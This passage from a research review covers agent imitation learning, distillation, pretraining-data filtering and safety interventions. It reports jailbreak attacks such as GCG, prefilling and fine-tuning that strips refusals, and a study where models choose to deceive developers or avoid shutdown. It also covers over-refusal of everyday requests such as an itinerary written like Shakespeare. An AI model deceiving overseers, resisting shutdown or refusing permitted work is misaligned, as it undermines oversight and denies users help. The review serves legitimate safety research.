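For world modelling, the agent tries other buttons and learns to predict a short summary of each resulting page. "Prev" leads back to the search results, and "Buy Now" leads to a thank-you page that shows a score for the purchase. The summary leaves out the score's value, so the model can learn that clicking "Buy Now" completes the purchase, but not whether buying at that point was a mistake.

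For self-reflection, the model writes that "non-ears blue" meets the colour requirement, that going back would leave the colour unchosen, and that "blue with ears" might be the wrong style. The customer didn't mention ears, and the prompt asks the model to justify the expert's choice, so some of its reasons may be rationalisations of an arbitrary click.

Neither kind of example shows what to do after a wrong action, because the agent tries each alternative for only one step from a state on the expert's path. In the corridor, the record of these steps would include a step left onto the ledge but no steps taken from there.

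### The size of the gains

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in eight environments with three models, which had 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model. They are success rates, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
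|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 19.4 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 78.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 51.6 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 21.3 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 24.3 | 26.1 | 28.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing several searches) | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
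| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

World modelling worked best where pages respond predictably, as in WebShop. Self-reflection helped most with planning under constraints, adding 12.8 to 15 percentage points on TravelPlanner. The gains on realistic websites are small in absolute terms. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the 8B model's rise from 4.9% to 8.5% is about six more tasks. With world modelling, a 70B model trained with a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning improved from 13.3% to 16.4% on the same benchmark, or about five more tasks.

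Both methods also raised average scores on tasks that differed from the training tasks. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the 8B model scored 63.3% after imitation and 78.1% after world modelling, a much larger gain than on familiar tasks. On BFCLv3, self-reflection raised the 8B model's average, but only because the model did better with long, cluttered inputs. The model did slightly worse when a necessary function or argument was missing and it should have noticed the problem instead of continuing.

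The methods also needed fewer demonstrations. With an eighth of WebShop's 1,571 demonstrations, or half of ALFWorld's, they beat imitation trained on the full set. World modelling kept improving with more alternative actions per state, while self-reflection worked best with two to four, partly because a longer list is more likely to include an action that would also have succeeded.

Reinforcement learning afterwards narrowed the gap on WebShop but did not close it. The 3B model reached 82.0% from an imitation start, 89.8% from self-reflection and 92.2% from world modelling, compared with 3.9% without any of these starts. But on Musique, the question set that supplied SearchQA's training tasks, the 7B model finished slightly higher from imitation, at 47.7, than from the other two starts, at 45.9 and 46.5.

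### Looking for the cause

Zhang and colleagues compared their methods with others that use less of the record. All of these results are for the 8B model.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation plus reasons written without seeing outcomes | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preference training on the same wrong actions | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| World modelling | 58.6% | 85.9% |
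| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 85.2% |

Adding reasons for the expert's actions is therefore not enough. If a model explains an expert's action without seeing the results of that action or the alternatives, it may invent facts, which further training then reinforces. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing outcomes, because these reasons also left out the alternative actions.

Preference training raises the probability of the expert's action relative to a rejected one, here taken from the same record, but does not show the model what happens after either one. On WebShop, it produced about half the gain that world modelling did. That figure is generous, because training collapsed within tens of steps and the reported result comes from the best version before the collapse. The result suggests that seeing outcomes teaches a model something beyond the fact that an action is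 wrong, although a more stable form of preference training might have narrowed the difference.

World modelling also used far more data. On WebShop, it used 122,954 transitions, compared with 15,464 expert steps. Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the total number of training updates equal, but their figures for ALFWorld are hard to reconcile with that. One pass over its 189,279 transitions in batches of 16 takes about 11,800 updates, while two passes over the 21,031 expert steps take about 2,600. Collecting the data also takes time and requires an environment that can return to the same state after every wrong action. A simulated shop can do this by undoing a purchase, but a real shop may not be able to.

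### Training on the wrong consequences

A stricter test would keep the amount and type of training the same but make the consequences false. Che, Yan and colleagues ran such a test on a related method in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026). They rewarded an agent for how closely its prediction of the next observation matched the real one. In one control, they replaced the real observation with one from an unrelated step, and in another, they set the reward by coin flip. The table shows the results for a 7B model on ALFWorld, with a list of allowed actions in the prompt.

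| Reward based on | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on unrelated observations ruined the agent's predictions but kept about 90% of the gain in single-attempt success. When agents weren't given the list of allowed actions, those trained on the true observations did worse than both control groups.

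With each of the three kinds of training, the agent weighed more alternatives. The share of steps it spent stuck in loops fell from 25% to 2–3%, and the share on which it carried out no valid action fell from 63% to 20% or less. An agent that starts out this badly can improve a lot without learning anything true about its environment.

This doesn't overturn the early-experience results. Zhang and colleagues measured gains over models that had already learned from thousands of expert actions, which leaves less room for this sort of improvement. They also used supervised learning instead of rewards. But some of their examples could teach similarly basic lessons. In one Tau-Bench example, the alternative actions all use a slightly wrong name for a tool, and the outcome is an "unknown action" error. They didn't test training on mismatched outcomes, so we don't know how much of the gain depends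 on the outcomes being true.

There is some evidence that how accurately a model represents its environment can matter. Che and colleagues cite an experiment with Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

### A teacher for the student's own text

Early experience gives the agent no guidance once it leaves the expert's path, but *on-policy distillation* does. A smaller model, the student, writes an answer or attempts a task, and a stronger model, the teacher, assesses each token the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to watching a grandmaster play, where the moves are excellent but a novice rarely reaches the positions. On-policy distillation is more like having every move of one's own games graded. The company names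 DAgger as an inspiration.

For a token x that the student has written, the penalty is

log p(x | student) − log p(x | teacher)

where each model sees the same preceding text. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If they agree, it is zero. Averaged over the student's choices, this quantity is the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training lowers it in the situations the student itself creates.

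In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the action the student took, whereas in DAgger an expert supplies the action they would have taken. Both methods can teach a student how to act in the off-path states it reaches, but not what its wrong actions lead to.

### Against fine-tuning on demonstrations

Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8B model that had trained on 400,000 of a teacher model's answers and scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend line, the company estimated that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's answers instead would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

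*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning on a teacher's successful runs with on-policy distillation. The task is software repair, in which an agent works through many turns. With a 4B student, fine-tuning solved 22.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and distillation solved 23.4%, a difference of about two problems. With an 8B student, fine-tuning solved 23.4% and distillation solved 26.2%.

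A method closer to DAgger did better than either, reaching 27.3% and 29.8%. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. As in DAgger, the student trains on the teacher's choice of action no matter which of them acts. The teacher's turns help early in training, when a weak student acting alone soon reaches a position it can't recover from, and the teacher can only show what it would do in runs that are already failing.

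Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's choices were from the teacher's in states the student had reached by itself. During fine-tuning on the teacher's runs, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that a language agent can drift from its teacher in states it reaches by itself while still training on good examples.

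The advantage of training on the student's own text largely disappears on short answers. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, changed only who wrote the training text. Their main student models had 1 billion parameters, and the answers averaged about 100 tokens. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of loss function mattered more. Forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, gave 71–73% accuracy whoever wrote the text, while reverse KL gave 35–72%.

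Training on the student's own text did help on arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training, with accuracy 10–15% higher. But after further reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, students that had trained on the teacher's text did best. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy distillation with reverse KL scored highest, though Piskorz and colleagues ran each version only once.

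These results fit the idea that compounding errors do much damage only in long tasks, but they don't establish it, because the software agents and the puzzle-solving students differ in many ways besides task length. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), where the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information, training on the teacher's text did substantially worse than correcting the student's own text.

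### When the teacher is a poor guide

A student that learns only from a teacher's scores tends to finish near the teacher's level. In *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026), plain on-policy distillation raised a small model's success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 7.9% to 44.3%, close to its teacher's 47.0%. A higher-scoring teacher isn't always more useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student's training hasn't already covered.

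The teacher model can also fail to penalise a mistake heavily. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave high penalties to the tokens that began this reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A student trained this way can learn where the error began without learning to detect it later and go back.

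Such feedback is piecemeal, so in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the teacher write a whole step in response to the student's work. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the teacher corrects the student's first error, and the student then continues alone. The method also filters out the teacher's errors, because DAgger assumes that the expert is reliable, which is often untrue when the expert is another language model.

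## Does filtering harmful text out of pretraining make a model safer?

Filtering makes a model safer when the harm depends on specialised facts that few documents contain. It works less well against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, and a model pretrained only on the cleanest text can be easier to misuse. Rewriting harmful text, labelling it or adding good examples has usually improved safety more than removing it.

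Pretraining resembles behaviour cloning, so the argument for filtering text is the same as for filtering robot recordings. A model is less likely to copy what it hasn't seen. Developers still filter for this reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that remove "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data from a language model's training text.

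For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected text. Removing toxic text made the models generate less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of data selection but did not eliminate them.

### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that is better at recognising toxic text is also easier to detoxify. They pretrained models of 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they treat as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of clean text the same and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points.

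Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. Without treatment, they also wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. The researchers then tried several treatments. One was *steering*, which finds directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text and shifts the activity towards the harmless side as the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were when given prompts from Toxigen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. An automatic rater scored the continuations from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

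| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model pretrained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained on clean data alone, but it ended up less toxic under every treatment. The difference was large with steering and preference training but under two points with supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit depends heavily on which treatment the developer uses. With steering, a 10% share of 4chan text gave the best results, and larger shares gave worse results that were still better than those from clean data alone.

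### Is toxicity easier to separate?

Li, Chen and colleagues think that reading more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Networks often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal activity. They have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1), the researchers define

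entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A pattern's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in only four dimensions, adding more examples of a rare pattern made it less entangled. A model that has read little toxic text may likewise represent toxicity along a direction that it shares with unrelated concepts, so steering would disturb those concepts too.

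To check this in the larger models, the team used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only the activity in one part of the network. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. But the 4chan model also had more parts where probes were especially accurate, and steering acts on those parts.

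The side effects of steering fit this explanation less well. If toxicity were easier to separate, steering should do less damage to the model's other abilities. Weak steering raised the loss on ordinary web text by 0.03 in both models, but strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the model trained on 10% 4chan text and by 0.28 in the clean model.

A fairer comparison is between models that steering has damaged equally. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering had nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. On Toxigen, the 4chan model then scored 8 for toxicity and the clean model 20, a clear advantage for the 4chan model. On a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, they scored 14 and 13, so that advantage disappeared.

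The study also tested an attack called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%. The toxic text gave no protection by itself, and some of its apparent benefit under steering may come from steering damaging the 4chan model's writing more. The models were also small, trained on at most 26 billion tokens. An automatic rater can also miss harm that doesn't sound toxic.

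### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) keep much of the information in harmful text but change how it is presented. Classifiers first score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model then rewrites text scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain the dangers. In one example, a page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

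The team rewrites text scored 4 or 5 as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turn these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education. They also insert a marker called a *harm tag* at random points in unsafe passages. When the trained model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by a harm tag.

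Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning that included refusals, all rejected nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
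| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals as well | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education as well | 20.0% |
| Adding harm tags and SafeBeam as well | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model 5 points worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But the filter removed even mildly sensitive text, so the result doesn't show that removing only the worst pages would have the same effect.

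The improvements came from what the researchers added back. Each row of the table builds on the one before, so it can't show, for example, how much moral education would have helped without the refusals. The last step also changes how the model generates text, so the data doesn't account for all of the improvement. Tagging during pretraining did matter, though. When the team used harm tags only in fine-tuning, attack success was about 30%.

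### When to start

Several of the same researchers then tested when to introduce the rewritten text, refusals and tags. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text only, then added these after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, a model that never received them was the least safe straight after pretraining, which supports the earlier finding about strict filtering.

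The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and a start at 20% worked best after fine-tuning on mathematics. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was generally best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the harm tag meant. However, SafeBeam worked much better against the GCG attack with a start at 20% or 60%. Models that started later saw fewer safety examples, but more examples did not consistently make a model safer.

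A model can represent harm more distinctly without behaving more safely. Probes distinguished safe from harmful text best in the models that had received the interventions from the start, but those models were not the safest with ordinary generation. The distinction seems to help most when a method such as steering or SafeBeam uses it.

### Judging the text as it goes

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) train the model to make this judgement itself. They divide the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and insert a *safety reflection* after each one. The reflection is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the type of harm. They also add an end-of-text marker after each unsafe segment, so the model learns to stop there. Each reflection applies to the segment just before it, unlike harm tags, which appear at random points in a passage.

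The researchers pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and used the same format in fine-tuning. They then tried a *prefilling attack*, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

| Where the reflections appeared | Harmful compliance under prefilling |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% |
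| Both | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining had no effect without matching fine-tuning, and fine-tuning alone provided most of the benefit. With reflections in both stages, the model also recognised more unsafe responses, 91% compared with 80% when reflections appeared only in fine-tuning. The wider range of examples in pretraining may explain this difference.

Anyone who can download the model and fine-tune it freely can still remove most of the protection. Li, Tang and colleagues assume that the developer controls fine-tuning, can mix in about 30 examples with reflections, and can prompt the model to begin each answer with a reflection. Under these conditions, attacks succeeded 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without these conditions, the rates rose to about 21% and 80%.

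### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on these attacks, so safety evaluations should also include harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on topics that might sound dangerous, and found that their safety pretraining didn't increase refusals.

Li, Tang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tested the released safety-pretrained model on 300 everyday requests. They rated 88.7% of its responses as helpful, compared with 93.7% for their standard model and 96.0% for the one with reflections. The safety-pretrained model refused to write an advertisement for nappies and an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling the latter culturally inappropriate.

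The models also had different fine-tuning data, so the pretraining data may not be the cause. Sam and colleagues standardised fine-tuning and found that introducing the interventions earlier slightly improved compliance with everyday requests under ordinary generation. With SafeBeam, introducing them earlier led to slightly more refusals, but the remaining answers were more often helpful.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

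Filtering has worked much better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to return some of the harmless documents in the final stage of pretraining.

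The researchers tested the models on questions about biology related to such threats, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The model trained on unfiltered data got 43% right and the one trained on strongly filtered data got 35%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models rated each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably harm their general abilities.

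This ignorance was also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. An attacker could train for longer, but O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time.

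Filtering doesn't help if someone gives the model the missing information. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. *Circuit breaking*, a later training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

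### Stories about AI

Pretraining text also contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive or harm people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from these accounts how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on unfiltered data plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

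Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The generated documents covered situations from the main questions but not from the held-out ones.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
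| Accounts of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding accounts of aligned AI helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the accounts alone. Much of the effect remained after fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added accounts.

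The added documents often described an AI that considered the misaligned action, rejected it and explained why, much like the self-reflection examples that helped language agents. The filtered model had seen few such decisions of any kind. Tice and colleagues didn't test documents that left out the rejected action, so it isn't clear how much including it contributed.

The test is also easy, because picking the better of two written options is much simpler than behaving well over a long task. A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence of a preference either way. The added accounts also failed to prevent the kind of broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning on insecure code.

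After fine-tuning and preference training, the model pretrained with added accounts of misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, a result similar to that of the 4chan experiment. The extra bad examples may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target. But adding such accounts only late in pretraining could cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so adding them is not a dependable way to make a model safer.

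### Knowing how and knowing better

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. Instructions for a dangerous experiment require precise facts, which a model can't easily work out if the few documents containing them are filtered out. Insulting people and complying with harmful requests don't require such facts, so a model can pick up these tendencies from ordinary text. It may also need to have seen harmful text to recognise what it should avoid.

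They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models. The model pretrained on filtered text resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the unfiltered one, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance with harmful requests. This fits the distinction, but it isn't a controlled test, because the biology models were four times as large and had a different filter. A better experiment would remove each kind of text from the same corpus and run comparable attacks on the resulting models.

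Filtering does affect a model's tendencies. It lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points, and before any detoxification, the model trained without 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained with it. In both cases, filtering left the model with less bad behaviour to copy. The problem in the 4chan experiment appeared later, when the researchers tried to train or steer the filtered model away from its remaining toxicity.

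Filtering a subject out of a model's training data doesn't always stop the model from recognizing text about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that models with a subject such as medicine filtered out were only slightly worse at identifying text about it, and the gap narrowed as models grew. They explain that such a model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to spot this way because it mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text.

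Removing individual tokens about a subject made it easier to train the model to refuse questions on it, while removing whole documents made this harder. Token filtering may therefore let a developer keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject and still train it to refuse questions on it.

The distinction is least useful when people can use the same fact to cause harm or to prevent it. Li, Tang and colleagues studied this in an artificial world with invented drugs that lead to safe or dangerous outcomes. The model should be able to say what a drug does, including any dangerous effects, but should refuse to say which drug would produce a dangerous outcome.

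The model still gave harmful answers after filtering removed every text that went from a dangerous outcome back to its cause. It had learned to reason from safe outcomes back to drugs and still knew the drugs' side effects, so it could work out which drugs cause a dangerous outcome. It gave the harmful answer 31% of the time under a prefilling attack and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Safety reflections on the same data lowered these rates to 8% and 2%.

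Removing all mention of dangerous outcomes brought the success rate of both kinds of attack close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because some of the legitimate questions were about side effects. Warning a patient that two drugs together cause heart failure requires the same knowledge as helping a poisoner choose them, and the filtering removes that knowledge.

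## Does fine-tuning on safe behaviour teach a model to recognise danger?

Fine-tuning a robot on safe demonstrations improves its movements, but doesn't reliably teach it when those movements are dangerous. As the robot gets more skilled, it also completes more of the harmful tasks that need the same movements. Examples of refusals do teach language models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a model refuses often depends on how its answer begins. There is good evidence that a language model can recognise a harmful request even when it doesn't refuse it.

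### The same movement with a different outcome

A robot that doesn't put a power bank on a stove may have recognised the danger, or it may have failed to pick up the power bank. To distinguish these cases, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated scenes called twins. Both twins start from the same layout and require the same kind of movement, but the robot has to put the power bank on a tray in one and on a stove in the other. If a robot completes the safe twin but not the unsafe one, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

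They fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on 600 demonstrations, 100 for each of six safe tasks. The data contained no unsafe instructions and no accidents. They then tested an early and a final version of each model on both twins. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. On an unsafe twin, success means the robot completed the hazardous act.

| Model | Early, safe twin | Early, unsafe twin | Final, safe twin | Final, unsafe twin |
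|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 3.8% | 2.2% | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| NORA | 4.0% | 3.2% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| π0 | 3.2% | 0.7% | 31.0% | 25.8% |

In all four models, success on the unsafe twins rose along with success on the safe ones. The early versions did little harm because they could complete few tasks of any kind. The final version of OpenVLA-OFT did little harm for the same reason, though the last column alone would make it look like the safest model.

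### Attempting, committing and completing

Completion rates can also make a skilled model look safer than it is, because a robot may nearly complete a hazardous act and then drop the object. Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore record two earlier stages. The robot *attempts* the task when its gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. It *commits* when the gripper or the object reaches a position where the outcome is imminent, such as just above the stove. The next table shows how often the final models reached each stage in a larger set of ten tasks, with the safe twin first and the unsafe twin second.

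| Model | Attempted | Committed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 54% / 43% | 14% / 13% | 7% / 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 73% / 70% | 53% / 44% | 25% / 22% |
| NORA | 82% / 69% | 68% / 50% | 28% / 23% |
| π0 | 86% / 80% | 66% / 61% | 36% / 33% |

π0 committed to the hazardous act in 61% of unsafe trials, nearly twice as often as it completed one. The difference was mostly clumsiness. Once π0 had committed, it finished about 55% of the time on the safe twins and 54% on the unsafe ones, so it showed no sign of stopping at the last moment because of the danger.

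NORA committed noticeably less often on the unsafe twins. This might reflect some caution, or it might be because the objects in the safe and unsafe twins differ physically and some may be harder to grasp. The same doubt applies to a task where the hazard was putting an egg in a microwave. π0 committed in 35% of safe trials and 11% of unsafe ones, and all four models completed the unsafe version much less often.

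In a test with a real robot arm, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. The tasks included handing objects to a soft mannequin representing a baby and pushing utensils into an unplugged power strip.

### Ignorance or obedience

The twins rule out lack of skill as the main reason for the robots' behaviour on the safe and unsafe tasks. They don't show whether a robot failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and carried on. Every demonstration showed an arm following its instruction, which fits the rules "do as instructed" and "do as instructed unless it is dangerous" equally well. The safe and dangerous corridors posed the same problem, but here the robot can see the stove and read the word for it. Its pretrained network may already contain the information needed to choose between the two rules.

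Chen, Gao and colleagues think such knowledge is partly available but that the robots' actions don't reflect it. They gave a separate vision-language model the image, the instruction and a short description of the planned movement, and asked it whether to let the robot proceed. It stopped 83% of the unsafe tasks and 14% of the safe ones. Without the image, it stopped 92% of the unsafe tasks and 25% of the safe ones, so the instruction alone was enough to identify most of the danger. But the model never objected to the robot throwing a gold ring or an identity card in the bin.

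This shows that a model can recognise many of the hazards from the robot's inputs, but not that the robot's own network had recognised them. The judge was a different model and, unlike the robot, was asked directly about safety.

The researchers also trained the robots to refuse, by mixing safe demonstrations one to one with demonstrations of refusal. In these, the arm starts the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its resting position before the point of commitment. The learned refusals remained brittle in some conditions. This may be because a demonstration of refusal shows the arm turning back but not what would have happened if it had continued. The robot still has to infer from the examples which feature of the scene made turning back the right choice.

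### Safe habits on unfamiliar tasks

A student that copies a careful teacher's precautions without knowing the reason for them may not know when a new task needs them. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, tested this by training matched students on demonstrations from two kinds of teacher, one that took precautions and one that did the same tasks but ignored safety. They measured how much each student's actions differed from its own teacher's on familiar and new tasks.

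| Student | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Prepares for gusts | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Office software agent | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Office software agent | Follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The quadcopter's error is a scaled squared difference between the student's and the teacher's rotor commands. The student receives the quadcopter's position, motion and destination, but not the locations of the 25 forbidden cubes. Its recordings show the teacher flying around some of the cubes. The student may have to get past others on the way to a new destination, and nothing in the recordings shows what is wrong with flying through them.

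The software agent creates and updates customer records. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, in one version with seven safety rules in its prompt and in the other with none. The rules required it, for example, to warn the user before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits, and to give notice before saving a deal worth more than $5,000. Slutzky and colleagues kept only tasks on which both versions succeeded in every run, which left 270 runs from each. The student, a 1-billion-parameter model, was trained on 24 types of task and tested on 6 others.

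The careful teacher's student had an error rate 9.5 percentage points higher on the new tasks than on familiar ones, compared with 1.2 points for the other student. Any action that differs from the teacher's counts as an error, even a warning in slightly different words, so these figures aren't accident rates. But the two students did about equally well on familiar tasks, so the difficulty of matching the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

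The student also never saw the rules and had to infer them from the warnings. An agent with the rules in its prompt might do much better on new tasks. The experiment shows that safety rules are hard to teach through demonstrations alone, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can read the rules.

### Why precautions might be harder to transfer

Slutzky and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies partly in safety itself. Suppose that Q is a description of a task in numbers and K(Q) is the best controller for it. If a small change in Q requires a large change in K, practising similar tasks is poor preparation for a new one. The *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity:

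Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ over all pairs of tasks

They compare two controllers for a simple linear system. One does best under ordinary random noise, and the other, the "safe" one, does best against the worst possible disturbances. Under certain conditions, they prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe)

Here A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B describes the effect of the actions, and R describes the penalty on them. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the directions of A, B and R line up.

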